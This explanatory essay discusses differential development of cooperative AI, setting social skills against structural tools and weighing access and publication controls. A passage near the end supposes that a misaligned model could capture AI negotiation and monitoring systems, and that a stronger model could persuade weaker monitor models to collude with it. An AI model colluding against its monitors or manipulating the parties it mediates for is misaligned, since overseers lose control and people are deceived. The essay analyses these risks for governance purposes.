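General progress in AI weakens the argument for holding back social skills, because companies will keep making models that understand people better whatever cooperation researchers do. A staff member of the Cooperative AI Foundation, writing in *Cooperative AI*, gave this as a reason for the field to study and steer these abilities rather than see its role as advancing them. General progress also helps with structural tools, especially software and proofs, but it helps less with chips and inspectorates, which take the longest to develop.

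Delay also means losing benefits. Suppose AI mediation would save people $50 million a year in failed talks and legal fees, but cause $20 million a year of harm through manipulation. Safeguards due in two years would reduce the harm to $5 million a year. Waiting for them would lose a net benefit of $30 million in each of those two years, and would gain nothing afterwards unless an early release made the safeguards harder to add. The calculation changes if the early harm exceeds $50 million a year or if some of it is irreversible, which is the worry about a misaligned system with strong influence over others. For ordinary commercial disputes, speeding up the safeguards looks better than delaying the mediator.

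### Three positions that draw the line differently

The Cooperative AI Foundation is also cautious about some structural tools, since its course counts commitment and punishment as dual-use. The foundation says nobody yet has a clear answer to what differential development would mean in its field. It advises researchers to consider the risks before they start or publish a project, since they often cannot undo either step, and to ask safety-minded colleagues when in doubt.

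*Differential Progress in Cooperative AI* (Clifton and Martin, 2022) proposed that the Cooperative AI Foundation concentrate on skills that robustly improve social welfare, and that researchers first work out how to measure this. The foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities* now invites proposals on whether it is possible to advance such skills selectively. It distinguishes capability, what a system can do, from propensity, what it tends to do. A developer might train a capable negotiator to be honest, but a thief who copied the model could train it to lie. A posted price has no comparable propensity to alter, although whoever sets it can still set it unfairly.

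Forethought chooses among versions of each technology, preferring those it calls "defence-favoured". It expects that good ones exist for everything it describes, but is not yet confident which they are. It considers transparent facilitation and widely available "charter tech", software that reads an organisation's rules and predicts how someone could abuse them, among the applications least open to misuse. It worries most about confidential coordination. Facilitation is largely a social skill and confidential computation is a structural tool, so Forethought's ranking partly reverses one that puts every structural tool first.

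The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed that governments deliberately speed up the development of some social skills in AI. In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, he proposed that an international project have a monopoly only on large training runs aimed at automating AI research or producing other potentially catastrophic technologies. Outside that monopoly, governments would encourage helpful abilities, including finding trades and treaties that benefit all sides. The United States could benefit even if a rival had such a system, because the rival would also become better at spotting deals worth making.

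That system would need to predict what each government would accept, which is the kind of ability the foundation is cautious about. MacAskill acknowledged that outsiders might modify a permitted model to give it prohibited abilities. Similarly, someone could take a model that finds fair treaties and retrain it to find unfair ones that the other side would sign by mistake.

MacAskill's funding methods may suit structural tools better than social skills. One is an advance market commitment, in which a government promises to buy a product if someone builds it to an agreed standard. In the previous section's example, an auditor cost $50 million to develop but was worth only $40 million to the two companies. A government promise of $15 million would make it worth building. The government could require the auditor to catch, say, 95% of planted violations. Such a test would be harder to write for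 an AI that must never manipulate anyone.

Critics of AI coordination tools also warn that if AI systems negotiate for people, settle their disputes, monitor their agreements and store profiles of what they want, anyone who captured those systems would gain power over all of these activities at once. The captor could be a hacker, the company that runs the systems, or a misaligned model. Operators could reduce the risk by using older models that are probably too weak to scheme effectively, or by running them alongside newer ones and investigating disagreements. Comparing models would help less if a stronger one could persuade the weaker ones to cooperate with it. Tools that contain no AI, such as the missile sensor, avoid this particular danger, but the thefts from cryptocurrency services show that attackers can capture simpler systems too.

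### Tool, version or access?

These disagreements are partly about which options to compare. "Commitment devices" is too broad a category for a funder to accept or reject as a whole. In the disaster game, a device that A can use alone lets A extort B's coin, while one that needs both signatures does not. "Social skills" is also too broad, since a facilitator who shows everyone the same summary has less room to manipulate them than one who sends each person a private message.

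Choosing the right version protects a possible victim who is a party to the agreement, because designers can then require that party's consent or limit what it reveals. It does not protect outsiders. The two chemical firms in the cartel example would both sign willingly, and they would use much the same meters and deposits that two AI companies would need for a slowdown. Regulators can separate these uses only by deciding who may use the equipment and for what purpose.

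Such access rules work only if someone controls the supply. Sandberg reviewed past attempts to restrict technologies and found that they worked best when the technology needed large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people wanted it, or when one body made and enforced the decision. They tended to fail when the technology was cheap and easy to copy. In the 1990s the United States tried to limit the spread of strong encryption, but people could too easily share the code across borders. Governments could therefore control access to inspection data or a jointly guarded enclave, but probably not to a garbled circuit or a smart contract.

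When anyone can copy a tool, the important decision is whether to publish it. A safe version can become the default for honest users, but others can still write an unsafe one. A researcher who finds an easier way to make irrevocable one-sided threats should consider not publishing it.

A funder who chose this way would back posted prices, commitments that both parties must sign, and verification that reveals little beyond compliance. The funder would also back transparent facilitation, even though it is a social tool, but not one-sided commitments. A chip register would need access rules before it had any entries, because an enemy air force could use the inspectors' list of data centre locations to choose bombing targets.
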